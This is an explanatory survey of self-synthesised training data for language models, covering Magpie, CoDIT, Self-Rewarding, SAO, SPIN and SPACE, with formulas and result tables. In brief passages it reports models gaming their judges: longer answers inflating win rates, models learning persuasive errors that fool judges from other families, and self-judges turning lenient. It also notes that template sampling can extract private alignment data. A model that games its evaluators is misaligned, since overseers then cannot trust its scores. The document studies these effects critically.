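*BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for the humanities and social sciences, tested whether human web text is still a better answer than a model's own. It used the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B to clean up web documents, write a request for each and then answer that request itself. The model's answer scored higher than the web text in 77.6 per cent of cases and lower in 15.7 per cent, when both were graded on qualities such as readability and emotional depth.

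The grader was again Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may overrate its own writing. It agreed with the majority of human raters 86 per cent of the time, but they measured this only on model-written texts, so the grader could still be biased against web text.

Their training results do not depend on that grader. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a DPO loss on preference pairs in which the web text was always marked as better. Its average over 17 tests fell from 60.70 to 60.40. The training loss dropped unusually fast, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise the source of a text by its surface features. When they instead marked the higher-graded response as better, the average rose to 61.93. Qwen3-8B was already a capable assistant, whereas Humpback started from a base model that had not yet been trained to answer requests.

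In the best version, which reached 63.05, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote a slightly worse copy of whichever response had the higher grade, with less emotion and literary variety, and this copy served as the rejected response in the pair. The model's own response usually had the higher grade, so most of these pairs probably contain no human-written response.

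## How Magpie and SAO draw data from a tuned open model

In the more successful descendants of Humpback, a tuned open-weight model wrote the responses, and the human document often supplied little more than a topic. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) left out the document too, and obtained both requests and answers from Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models without giving them a seed example or even an instruction to write anything.

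### The template as the whole prompt

The markers around each speaker's turn form a fixed template. For Llama 3 Instruct, a request inside its template looks like this:

| Part of the input | Content |
|---|---|
| Before the request | A marker that opens a header, the word "user", a marker that closes the header |
| The request | What materials should I use to build a nest? |
| After the request | A marker that ends the turn, then a second header with the word "assistant" |

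Magpie sends the model only the first row. In Llama's fine-tuning data, a user's message always followed this header, so Llama continues it with a plausible user message, such as the question about the nest, and stops when it produces the end-of-turn marker. Magpie then adds the third row, and Llama answers the question ("Building a nest! That's a wonderful project!").

Prompt masking makes this harder to explain, because models trained this way are not directly trained to produce requests. Xu and colleagues report that Magpie works even on such models. They suspect that the models implicitly memorize requests from their training data, but leave the question open. Pretraining may also help, since ordinary text contains many questions.

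Xu and colleagues sampled requests at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which gives more variety. As the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.2, the average distance from a request to its nearest neighbour (measured on numerical representations of their meaning) increased from 0.33 to 0.50, while the average quality grade fell from 3.2 to 2.9 out of 5. For the answers, they had Llama always choose the most probable token, which they thought was more likely to come from its training data.

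More than half of the larger model's requests are for information, and others are for stories, plans or advice. One request is the old riddle about three unlabelled switches and three light bulbs, which probably appeared many times in Llama's training data.

### Four million pairs and eight filters

Llama 3 8B Instruct produced 3 million pairs, called Magpie-Air, and the 70B version produced 1 million, called Magpie-Pro. On four GPUs, the smaller model took about an hour and a half to write its 3 million requests and 50 hours to answer them. At cloud prices, Magpie-Air would cost about $0.12 per thousand pairs and Magpie-Pro about $1.10. Self-Instruct cost about $11 in fees per thousand instructions.

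Xu and colleagues offer eight measures for filtering the data. The first two are the lengths of the request and the answer. The next three are the request's category, quality and difficulty, as labelled by Llama 3 8B Instruct itself. The sixth is the distance to the nearest neighbour, which helps identify duplicates. The last two are a separate reward model's score for the answer and the difference between that score and its score for an answer by the Llama 3 base model.

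The filter for Magpie-Air keeps requests of at least "good" quality and "medium" difficulty, removes duplicates, and requires the answer to score higher than the base model's. Magpie-Pro's main filter accepts "average" requests and sets a minimum reward. Each filter then keeps the 300,000 remaining pairs with the longest answers, which is a tenth of Magpie-Air and three tenths of Magpie-Pro.

The preference for long answers matters because model judges also favour them, so AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a length-controlled win rate alongside the ordinary one to reduce the effect of answer length. Students trained on Magpie-Pro data from three of the filters had almost the same length-controlled win rate, between 24.9 and 25.2 per cent. Their ordinary win rates were 25.1 per cent without the final selection by length, 26.5 with it, and 29.5 when looser quality rules left more long answers to choose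 from. The gain of about four points seems to reflect answer length rather than quality.

### How close the students came to Llama 3 Instruct

Xu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on each dataset with supervised fine-tuning alone. They compared the resulting models with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had made from the same base with over 10 million examples and further preference training. Arena-Hard, in the last column, compares each model's answers to 500 difficult requests with those of an early GPT-4. All figures are percentages.

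| Training data | Examples | Win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct with Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100,000 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| WildChat, real requests with OpenAI models' answers | 652,000 | 10.6 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Magpie-Air, unfiltered | 300,000 | 21.7 | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, unfiltered | 300,000 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 15.9 |
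| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 29.5 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| Meta's own, for Llama 3 8B Instruct | Over 10 million | 22.6 | 22.9 | 20.6 |

The Magpie students matched or beat Meta's model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and fell short of it on Arena-Hard. Comparing Magpie's 300,000 examples with Meta's 10 million makes the method look more data-efficient than it is, because the teachers had already been trained on Meta's data. Magpie-Air's teacher is the model in the last row, and its student starts from the same base. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would tie with it, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 the two nearly tied. Magpie-Pro's teacher is almost nine times the size of its student.

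The comparison with Self-Instruct is fairer because the same Llama model wrote 100,000 examples by each method. Training on Magpie's examples gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.2 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for Self-Instruct's. Xu and colleagues found that the Self-Instruct requests mostly repeated the patterns of the human-written seeds.

They also had Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which they rate as similar to Llama 3 8B Instruct or slightly weaker, answer the filtered Magpie-Air requests. The length-controlled rate fell from 22.7 to 15.0 per cent. They conclude that Magpie's success depends little on which model writes the answers, since 15.0 still beat every other dataset they had tried with fine-tuning alone. But the score fell by a third, so the answers matter too. Llama may learn more easily from answers written by a model in the same family.

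The student did not acquire all of the teacher's abilities. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Meta's model scored 71.7 per cent and the Magpie-Pro student 47.9, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a shortage of reasoning tasks. They generated 150,000 more examples in mathematics, code and reasoning by placing a description of a specialist assistant before the template, which raised the score to 63.1. The student also refused 80 per cent of attempts to trick it into harmful answers, compared with 93 per cent for Meta's model.

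The largest improvement came from preference pairs. For each of 100,000 requests, Llama wrote five answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst for DPO. This doubled the Magpie-Pro student's length-controlled win rate to 50.1 per cent, level with GPT-4 Turbo. Magpie's best result therefore depended on an outside model to select the answers, and with a weaker reward model the win rate was 43.5 per cent.

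### What the samples carry over

Meta released Llama 3's weights but kept its instruction data private. Sampling from the template recovers some of what that data contained. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) tested how much by prompting a model in the same way and searching its training set for the closest match to each sample. The samples were far closer to the training examples than the researchers had expected. One sample and its match scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity in meaning but only 0.68 for similarity in characters, so a search for copied wording would probably have missed the match.

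Xu and colleagues say they want to create public data, not extract private data, but the procedure is the same for both. A Magpie dataset is probably in part a paraphrase of its teacher's training data. Their table of datasets lists Magpie's human effort as "No", but any human work behind Llama's 10 million examples was done before Magpie sampled from the model. If the teacher was also trained on a proprietary model's answers, the samples can pass on those answers. Closed models are less exposed to this method because their users normally can't control the template.

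Test questions can also leak into data generated this way. Xu and colleagues found close matches in the Magpie data for at most 10 of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, including "What's the capital of Australia?" That is too few matches to explain the results.

### Contrasting a tuned model with its base

A Magpie answer mixes what the teacher learned in pretraining with what it learned about being an assistant. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to keep only what it learned about being an assistant. They start from Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation transfers little of a teacher's knowledge, and infer that this knowledge is noise in the training data.

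Their method, CoDIT, runs the tuned teacher alongside the base model from which its makers built it. At each step, every candidate token $v$ receives the score

$$s(v) = \ln P_{\text{tuned}}(v) - \ln P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

and the program takes the token with the highest score. Suppose the tuned model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 and "Sure" 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.6 and 0.04. Ordinary decoding would favour "The". The contrastive scores are −0.18 for "The" and 2.30 for "Sure", so CoDIT writes "Sure", the word that tuning made more likely.

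The subtraction can also favor nonsense tokens. A stray symbol with a probability of 0.001 under the tuned model and 0.00001 under the base model would get the highest score, 4.61. CoDIT therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least $\alpha$ times that model's highest token probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff in this example is 0.05, which excludes the symbol.

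Ichinose and colleagues also give a mathematical reading of the score. If tuning changed the base model's parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, then

$$s(v) \approx \Delta\theta^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ln P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $v$ would push the base model, so CoDIT prefers tokens that push a model the way tuning pushed the teacher. When the team trained the base version of Olmo 3 7B on CoDIT answers from its tuned version, the resulting change had a cosine similarity of 0.149 with the change from the original tuning, compared with 0.132 for ordinary answers. The CoDIT value is higher, as predicted, but both are far below 1, the value for identical directions.

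In the main test, three open-weight teachers answered 250,333 requests that people had typed to chatbots, and three base models were trained on each teacher's answers. Training on CoDIT's answers gave a higher AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate than training on ordinary answers in all nine combinations, by 3.1 to 6.8 points and by 5.1 on average. The length-controlled win rate rose in eight combinations, and the average gain across all nine was 3.4 points. Scores on WildBench, which uses requests from real conversations, rose by 3.6 points on average, while scores on MT-Bench, a smaller test, rose in five combinations and fell in four. Language models judged all these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the trained models' answers were factually correct.

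Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1 on WildBench after training on CoDIT's answers from Gemma 3 27B, and 26.9 after training on Magpie-Pro. A newer teacher and real requests account for about four fifths of that gap, because training on Gemma's ordinary answers to the same requests, without contrastive decoding, already gave 48.3. CoDIT also needs the teacher's base version, which developers can't always download.

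### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The reward model that doubled Magpie's score was separate from the model being trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model for both roles. They started with the base model Llama 2 70B and the same kind of OpenAssistant seed pairs as Humpback, and added 1,630 examples of judging answers. To make these examples, they had the model explain and score answers that OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked, and kept the judgements that agreed with the volunteers' ranking.

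Each later round begins with new requests. The model writes four answers to each and scores every answer three times on a five-point scale, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs produces the model for the next round. The wording of the judging prompt greatly affects how well the model's rankings match human ones. Before any training on judgements, the model ranked 65.1 per cent of answer pairs as humans had with this prompt, and 26.6 per cent with the prompt Li and colleagues had used to grade Humpback's data.

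| Round | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Answer pairs ranked as humans did | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human seeds and judging examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 3,964 of its own preference pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 6,942 of its own preference pairs | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became slightly better at judging answers, although it saw no new examples of judging after the first round. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its judging improved along with its general ability to follow instructions. The accuracy of its top scores improved less steadily. When the model gave an answer full marks, human rankers agreed that it was the best one 44.3 per cent of the time after round two and 43.2 per cent after round three.

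In a blind comparison on 50 requests, the researchers also preferred the later rounds. However, accuracy on questions with known answers fell between the first round and the third, from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 35.5 to 31.9 per cent on Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already has.

Training also relied on two other models. Meta's tuned Llama 2 70B Chat wrote the new requests, though an additional experiment showed that the model in training could write them. Anthropic's proprietary Claude 2 compared versions of the model during training, which helped determine when to stop.

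### Self-Alignment Optimization

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove these helpers. In their method, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), one tuned model writes the requests, writes two answers to each, and judges which answer is better. The main experiments used Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B.

Gemma receives a short description of a person and writes one request that person might make. The descriptions come from Persona-Hub, a collection built automatically from web data. For the "newly hired general counsel at TurpCo Industries", Gemma wrote a request for a detailed report on the company's legal risks in the coming year. It then wrote two answers and compared them for relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. Both answers begin the report, although Gemma had no information about the company except its name.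 One became the preferred answer, so the pair could not teach Gemma to ask for the missing facts.

Yin and colleagues trained on 60,000 such pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference copy of the model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_c - \ell_r) - \gamma\big)$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen one should lead. They set $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 3. If the two averages are equal, the loss is 3.05. With averages of −0.5 and −0.9 it falls to 0.31. Taking an average prevents an answer from losing merely because it has more tokens. In a smaller trial with 10,000 pairs, SimPO gave a win rate of 74.0 per cent and DPO 49.8.

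On Arena-Hard, SAO raised Gemma's win rate from 40.8 to 54.3 per cent and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 20.6 to 28.1. Gemma's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, rose from 51.1 to 69.2. Gemma's average over six tests with known answers went from 74.3 to 74.4. It gained 2.6 points in truthfulness and lost 2.1 on GSM8K.

### Why the model's own requests worked better

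Yin and colleagues also took 10,000 requests from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Gemma answered these requests and judged its answers exactly as it had for the requests it generated itself. The open-weight Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the trained models.

| Source of requests | Win rate | Repeated requests |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, without personas | 62.5% | 45.7% |
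| Gemma, with personas | 72.3% | 0.7% |

Without personas, Gemma generated many requests based on the same few ideas. At least 744 of the 10,000 requests were for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. This repetitive set still outperformed UltraFeedback.

Yin and colleagues attribute the result to UltraFeedback's contents. Some of its requests are mathematics and reasoning problems with a correct answer, which Gemma struggles with. If Gemma can't tell which of two solutions is right, the resulting pair may teach it the wrong one. The persona requests mostly call for open-ended advice and reports, where a plausible verdict is easier to reach, and AlpacaEval tests much the same kind of writing. The finding therefore supports choosing requests that the judge can handle, but it doesn't show that a model's own requests are better for learning mathematics. The comparison also uses only the ordinary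 win rate, which favours student models that have learned to write long answers.

### Whether a self-judge rewards its own faults

A model that selects its own answers may reward whatever it already tends to do, including its mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels and with the verdicts of unrelated judges, and found that most judges favored models from their own family.

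SAO seems to have exploited more than that, because Gemma's scores also improved under judges from other model families. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 64.2 to 68.3 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, and from 61.3 to 71.9 with Qwen 2.5 72B. Another experiment split the writing and judging during training between Gemma and Llama 3 8B Instruct. When Llama wrote the answers and Gemma judged them, the trained Gemma reached 67.3 per cent, close to the 70.3 it reached when it did both. With the roles reversed, it reached only 58.4, against 56.5 before any training. Gemma's skill as a judge therefore mattered more than its writing, and its judgments were useful even on answers it hadn't written.

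Judges from different model families can agree and still be wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models against judges that had no access to a correct answer, and the models learned to make persuasive errors that also fooled judges from other families. Outside judges can therefore rule out a preference specific to Gemma, but not a weakness that most language models share.

Length is the clearest such weakness. Answers from Yuan and colleagues' model became 2.3 times as long over three rounds, and they acknowledge that this may explain part of its rising win rate. SAO shows the same pattern. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, Gemma's ordinary win rate rose by 28 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 4. A second round of SAO raised the ordinary rate by another 12 points, to 86.5 per cent, and the length-controlled rate by about 4.

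An example from Yin and colleagues illustrates the change. When asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, the original Gemma listed 10 and the trained one listed 33, with less about each. The longer list includes Emma Stone among actors who made their mark on Broadway before succeeding in film, but she was a film star years before her Broadway debut. The shorter list also had errors, such as a Tony Award that Meryl Streep never won, and training on Gemma's own verdicts did not prevent such errors.

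An outside judge might not remove this preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that human annotators share it and that reward models learn it from them. Some corrections make a reward model less accurate, particularly on requests that need a long answer.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) measured how much of the gain from self-rewarding remains when answer length is controlled. It repeated the method with Llama 3 8B Instruct, but treated answers with nearly equal scores as ties. If the best answer scores 5 and the worst 3, the shortest answer scoring above 4.8 becomes the chosen one and the longest scoring below 3.2 becomes the rejected one. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5 per cent to 26.9, 30.4, 34.9 and 35.5, while the average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters. Self-judging therefore improved the model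 by this measure, although the last round added only 0.6 percentage points.

The same project then trained the judge on the model's own choices between its judgements, and the judge became more lenient. Shown two judgements of one answer, the model chose the more generous one 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. The average score it gave to answers from the original Llama, which had not changed, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With nearly all scores close to full marks, the judge had less room to separate good answers from better ones, and the researchers stopped training it after two rounds. The final model still reached 39.4 per cent, so the leniency limited the method but did not undo its gains.

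Other models have ended up worse than they started. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran three rounds of self-judging on a Llama 3 8B model, and its length-controlled rate rose from 20.3 to 21.8 per cent, then fell to 16.9. The researchers suspect that reusing the same requests in every round partly caused the drop. Their own method, which computes rewards from the model's probabilities instead of asking it to judge, also declined in the third round.

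A single round of SAO can make a model worse if the model is a weak judge of its own answers. SAO lowered the length-controlled rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 21.9 to 20.1 per cent, although it raised that of the smaller Gemma 2 2B from 38.1 to 46.2 per cent. Yin and colleagues suspect that the Llama model could not reliably pick the better of its own answers.

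## How SPIN trains a model against its earlier self

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN needs no judge, unlike SAO and the self-rewarding methods, which depend on how well a model can judge its own answers. It starts from an ordinary set of instruction-response pairs and always treats the response in the set as better than the model's own.

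The starting model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs, and Chen and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on them no longer helped. The model's answers were still worse than the reference responses, however, and SPIN makes use of this gap. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model answers every prompt.
2. A copy of the model learns to tell these answers from the reference responses.
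3. The trained copy replaces the current model and writes the answers for the next round.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference response includes a caveat about having no current data and identifies buses as historically the most popular choice. The model's response gave exact shares, such as 55 per cent by car and 12 per cent by bicycle, which it had probably made up. Training makes the reference response more likely relative to the model's. A later version of the model responded that it lacked recent statistics and gave no percentages.

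### Why one network can play both parts

In the original adversarial game, the generator and the discriminator are separate networks. SPIN merges them through a short derivation. The discriminator gives each response a score $f$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(y) - f(y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(t) = \ln(1+e^{-t})$$

where $y$ is the reference response and $y'$ the current model's answer to the same prompt. The loss is small when the reference response scores much higher. Chen and colleagues rejected the simpler choice $\ell(t)=-t$ because it has no lower limit, so training could push the scores of the model's own answers towards minus infinity.

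The generator should then write responses that score well without moving too far from the current model, $p_{\text{old}}$. This is the penalised problem from which DPO starts, and it has the same solution:

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{f(y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the score gives $f(y) = \lambda \ln \big(p(y)/p_{\text{old}}(y)\big)$, plus a term that is the same for both responses and cancels. Any language model $p$ therefore defines a score, and Chen and colleagues restrict the discriminator to scores of this form, so training it means adjusting the parameters of a language model. Substituting the trained score into the solution above returns that same language model, so the trained discriminator is already the best generator for the next round.

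With the model in training written as $p_{\text{new}}$, the complete loss in the SPIN paper is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} - \lambda \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y')}{p_{\text{old}}(y')}\right)\right]$$

The frozen current model generates the answers $y'$, so no gradient has to pass through token sampling. SPIN thus avoids the problem that SeqGAN used reinforcement learning to solve.

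Since $\ell(t) = -\ln\sigma(t)$, this is the DPO loss. The reference response is the chosen half of each pair, the model's own answer is the rejected half, and the previous version of the model is the frozen copy. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) describe SPIN this way in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*. In practice, the two methods differ in their data. DPO needs somebody to compare two responses, while SPIN assumes the reference response is always better. DPO also usually uses a fixed set of pairs, while SPIN replaces the rejected answers as the model improves.

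### How far one round moves the model

If training reached the exact minimum of this loss, the new model would be

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the reference responses. In the earlier example of a prompt with two possible responses, the reference source gives the first one 80 per cent of the time and the current model 50, so the ratios in the bracket are 1.6 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 2$, the formula takes their square roots, 1.26 and 0.63. Multiplying each by 0.5 and rescaling so that they add up to one gives the first response a probability of 0.67. With $\lambda = 1$ the model reaches 0.80 at once, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it overshoots to 0.94.

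| $\lambda$ | First response after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | Over 0.9999 | Almost 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second round returns the model to where it began, and further rounds would keep alternating between the same two states. In this formula, each round multiplies the distance from the target (measured in log-odds) by $1 - 1/\lambda$, so the distance shrinks only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

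Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in every round except the last, where they raised it to 5. If each round minimised the loss exactly, a value of 0.1 would make the model swing further from the target each time. Their training stopped long before the minimum, after two passes through the data at a low learning rate, and this must be what kept their runs stable. Their convergence proof shows that a model that matches the reference distribution already minimises the loss, and that any other model fails to minimise it for some suitable $\lambda$. The proof does not show that repeated rounds with $\lambda = 0.1$ lead to the target.

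### Results with Zephyr

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, which Hugging Face made by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 conversations. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same set, using only the first turn of each conversation. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's answers, which doubled the number of training pairs to 100,000. All four rounds took about 36 hours on eight GPUs.

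The SPIN researchers tested the models on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which have known answers, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers out of ten. They numbered the training rounds from 0.

| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr after SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | – |
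| SPIN, iteration 0 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, iteration 1 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, iteration 3 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |
| DPO instead of SPIN | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | – |
| SPIN, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | – |

Gains in school mathematics (GSM8K) and truthfulness account for more than three quarters of the rise in the average. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point.

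SFT and SPIN both aim at a model that matches the reference responses. SFT only raises the probability of the reference text, while SPIN also lowers the probability of what the model currently writes instead, such as the invented percentages for Southampton. This difference helps explain SPIN's gain, which also depends on generating new answers. More training passes on the answers from iteration 0 soon stopped helping and never reached the level of iteration 1.

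The DPO model in the table started from the same Zephyr model as SPIN and trained on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. SPIN overtook it at iteration 1 without using GPT-4's judgements, but by then SPIN had trained on more pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the value of those judgements. Adding DPO after SPIN raised truthfulness by another five points, which suggests that GPT-4's preferences contained information missing from the reference responses.

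### Who wrote the "human" responses

Chen and colleagues describe the reference responses as human data throughout their theory, and present SPIN as a way to improve a model without help from a stronger one. But the responses in their experiments came from UltraChat, which they describe as about 1.4 million dialogues "produced using OpenAI's Turbo APIs", so a proprietary model wrote every response that they treated as human.

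In this experiment, SPIN was therefore a form of distillation with an unusual loss, applied to a model that had already learned from the same source. SPIN did not need GPT-4's preference labels, but it still relied on the proprietary teacher.

Another example in the paper shows what the student model learned from this teacher. The prompt asks how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns. The reference response disclaims access to the latest data and recommends official statistics. At iteration 2, the student also began by disclaiming recent data, but then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC with growth forecasts of 2.3 per cent for Horsham and 2.8 per cent for the region, which may well be invented. It had learned to give the disclaimer more thoroughly than it had learned to be cautious, much as models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023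 had learned its tone before the substance of its answers.

The loss doesn't require a proprietary teacher, and human-written responses would work in the same way. But SPACE and T-SPIN, the two main attempts to repair SPIN, also use 50,000 UltraChat responses, which their papers describe as human or expert annotations. Their results are evidence about the training method, but they are little evidence of how well it would work with human-written references.

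### The reference data as a ceiling

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of alignment, describes SPIN as adversarial imitation that recovers a policy at the level of the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of references therefore caps the model's performance.

SPIN's gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three, and the researchers concluded that the model had reached its limit. Their settings may have contributed, because they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ fifty-fold for the last one, and both adjustments make training change the model less.

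The reference answers limit how good a model trained with SPIN can get, and they can be worse than what the model already writes. Xie (2026), in *FormulaSPIN*, applied the method to spreadsheet formulas, checked 500 of the reference formulas by hand, and found that about 18 per cent could have been shorter or more natural. In one case the reference was A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, while a model after ordinary SFT had written SUM(A1:A5), which SPIN would treat as the mistake.

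### Correct answers in other words

SPIN treats every response the model generates as worse than the reference response, even when it is good. In theory this does no harm, because the update lowers a response's probability only when the model produces it more often than the reference source does. But the dataset has one reference response per prompt, so any other correct response can appear only as a rejected one, no matter how often the reference source would produce it.

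SPIN can penalize a correct spreadsheet formula because it differs from the reference. If the reference is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes the equivalent A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, SPIN lowers the probability of the long form. If another example has the long form as its reference and the model writes the short form, SPIN lowers the probability of the short form. Xie found that plain SPIN improved a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at first, then made it worse.

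To fix this, Xie runs both the model's formula and the reference. If the model's formula gives the wrong result, the pair gets full weight. If it is written differently from the reference but gives the right result, the pair gets at most a quarter of that weight. The program skips formulas that match the reference exactly or fail to run. The table gives the percentage of test formulas that matched the reference exactly and the percentage that produced the right result.

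| Training | Exact match | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2 | 81.1 |
| Plain SPIN | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| DPO on pairs labelled with GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| FormulaSPIN | 74.9 | 87.1 |

When Xie gave correct alternatives no weight, the model still produced the right result 86.9 per cent of the time, but its exact matches fell to 70.1 per cent. Almost all the gain in correctness therefore came from no longer penalising correct answers, and the small remaining penalty mainly taught the model the dataset's wording.

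Running the formulas replaced a model judge here and did better than labels from a proprietary model. Most requests to an assistant can't be checked by running a program. For example, no program can establish that the model's advice on a difficult conversation is as good as the reference answer.

Another risk is that the model learns to recognise a response's source by its surface features, as seems to have happened when Peng and colleagues always marked web text as better.

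### When the two responses coincide

A third weakness appears as the model improves. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt contains a news story and asks which song the singer Liam Payne dedicated to his grandfather. Mistral 7B first replied with a list of four songs. At iteration 2 of the paper's own method, the model gave the reference sentence word for word.

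Such a pair provides no training signal under SPIN's loss, because the two log-ratios are equal and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, whatever the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues apply $\ell$ to the difference between the log-ratios. Wang and colleagues instead write the loss as the difference of two $\ell$ terms, which is also constant in this case. They argue that every possible model is then optimal, and that this makes training unstable.

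The argument explains why progress stops, but it explains less well why scores fall, because a pair with no gradient wastes a training example without changing the model. Even when the model matches the source of the reference responses, the two responses in a pair can still differ, because they are separate draws from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues' proof shows that the model is then already at a minimum of the loss. The decline may come more from pairs that differ only slightly, where most of the remaining differences are accidents of wording that training continues to exaggerate.

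Wang and colleagues also found that both the reference responses and the model's own responses became less likely during SPIN's first round. The gap between them grew as intended because the likelihood of the model's own responses fell faster. Lambert describes the same effect in DPO as preference displacement. It is an awkward result for a method meant to imitate the reference responses.

Alami and colleagues had studied the instability earlier, with the small open-weight model Gemma 2B. They noticed that SPIN's published code takes the rejected answers from the two most recent versions of the model in equal parts, while the algorithm in the paper uses only the latest version. In their tests, which also added a penalty for moving away from the original model, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 to 47.60 over three rounds when the rejected answers came from two versions, but only from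 46.63 to 46.69 when they came from the latest version alone. Older answers are easier to tell from the references, so they may provide a useful training signal for longer.

### SPACE scores each response separately

SPACE, from December 2025, replaces the comparison within a pair with two separate judgements. Its name stands for Self-Play via Noise Contrastive Estimation, an older statistical technique that learns a distribution by telling its samples from artificial noise. In SPACE the noise is the model's own answers. With one such answer for each reference response, the loss is

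$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma(r(y)) + \ln\sigma(-r(y'))\big], \qquad r(y) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The first term of the loss rewards the model for making the reference response more likely than before, and the second rewards it for making its own answer less likely. Because the terms are separate, the model cannot satisfy the loss just by letting both likelihoods fall, with its own answer's falling faster.

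The quantity $\sigma(r(y))$ equals $p_{\text{new}}/(p_{\text{new}}+p_{\text{old}})$. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the best discriminator, with the new model in place of the real source. The loss is therefore lowest when the new model equals the reference source. In the example with two responses, the exact minimum is 0.80 after one round, and it stays there in later rounds because there is no $\lambda$ to make it overshoot.

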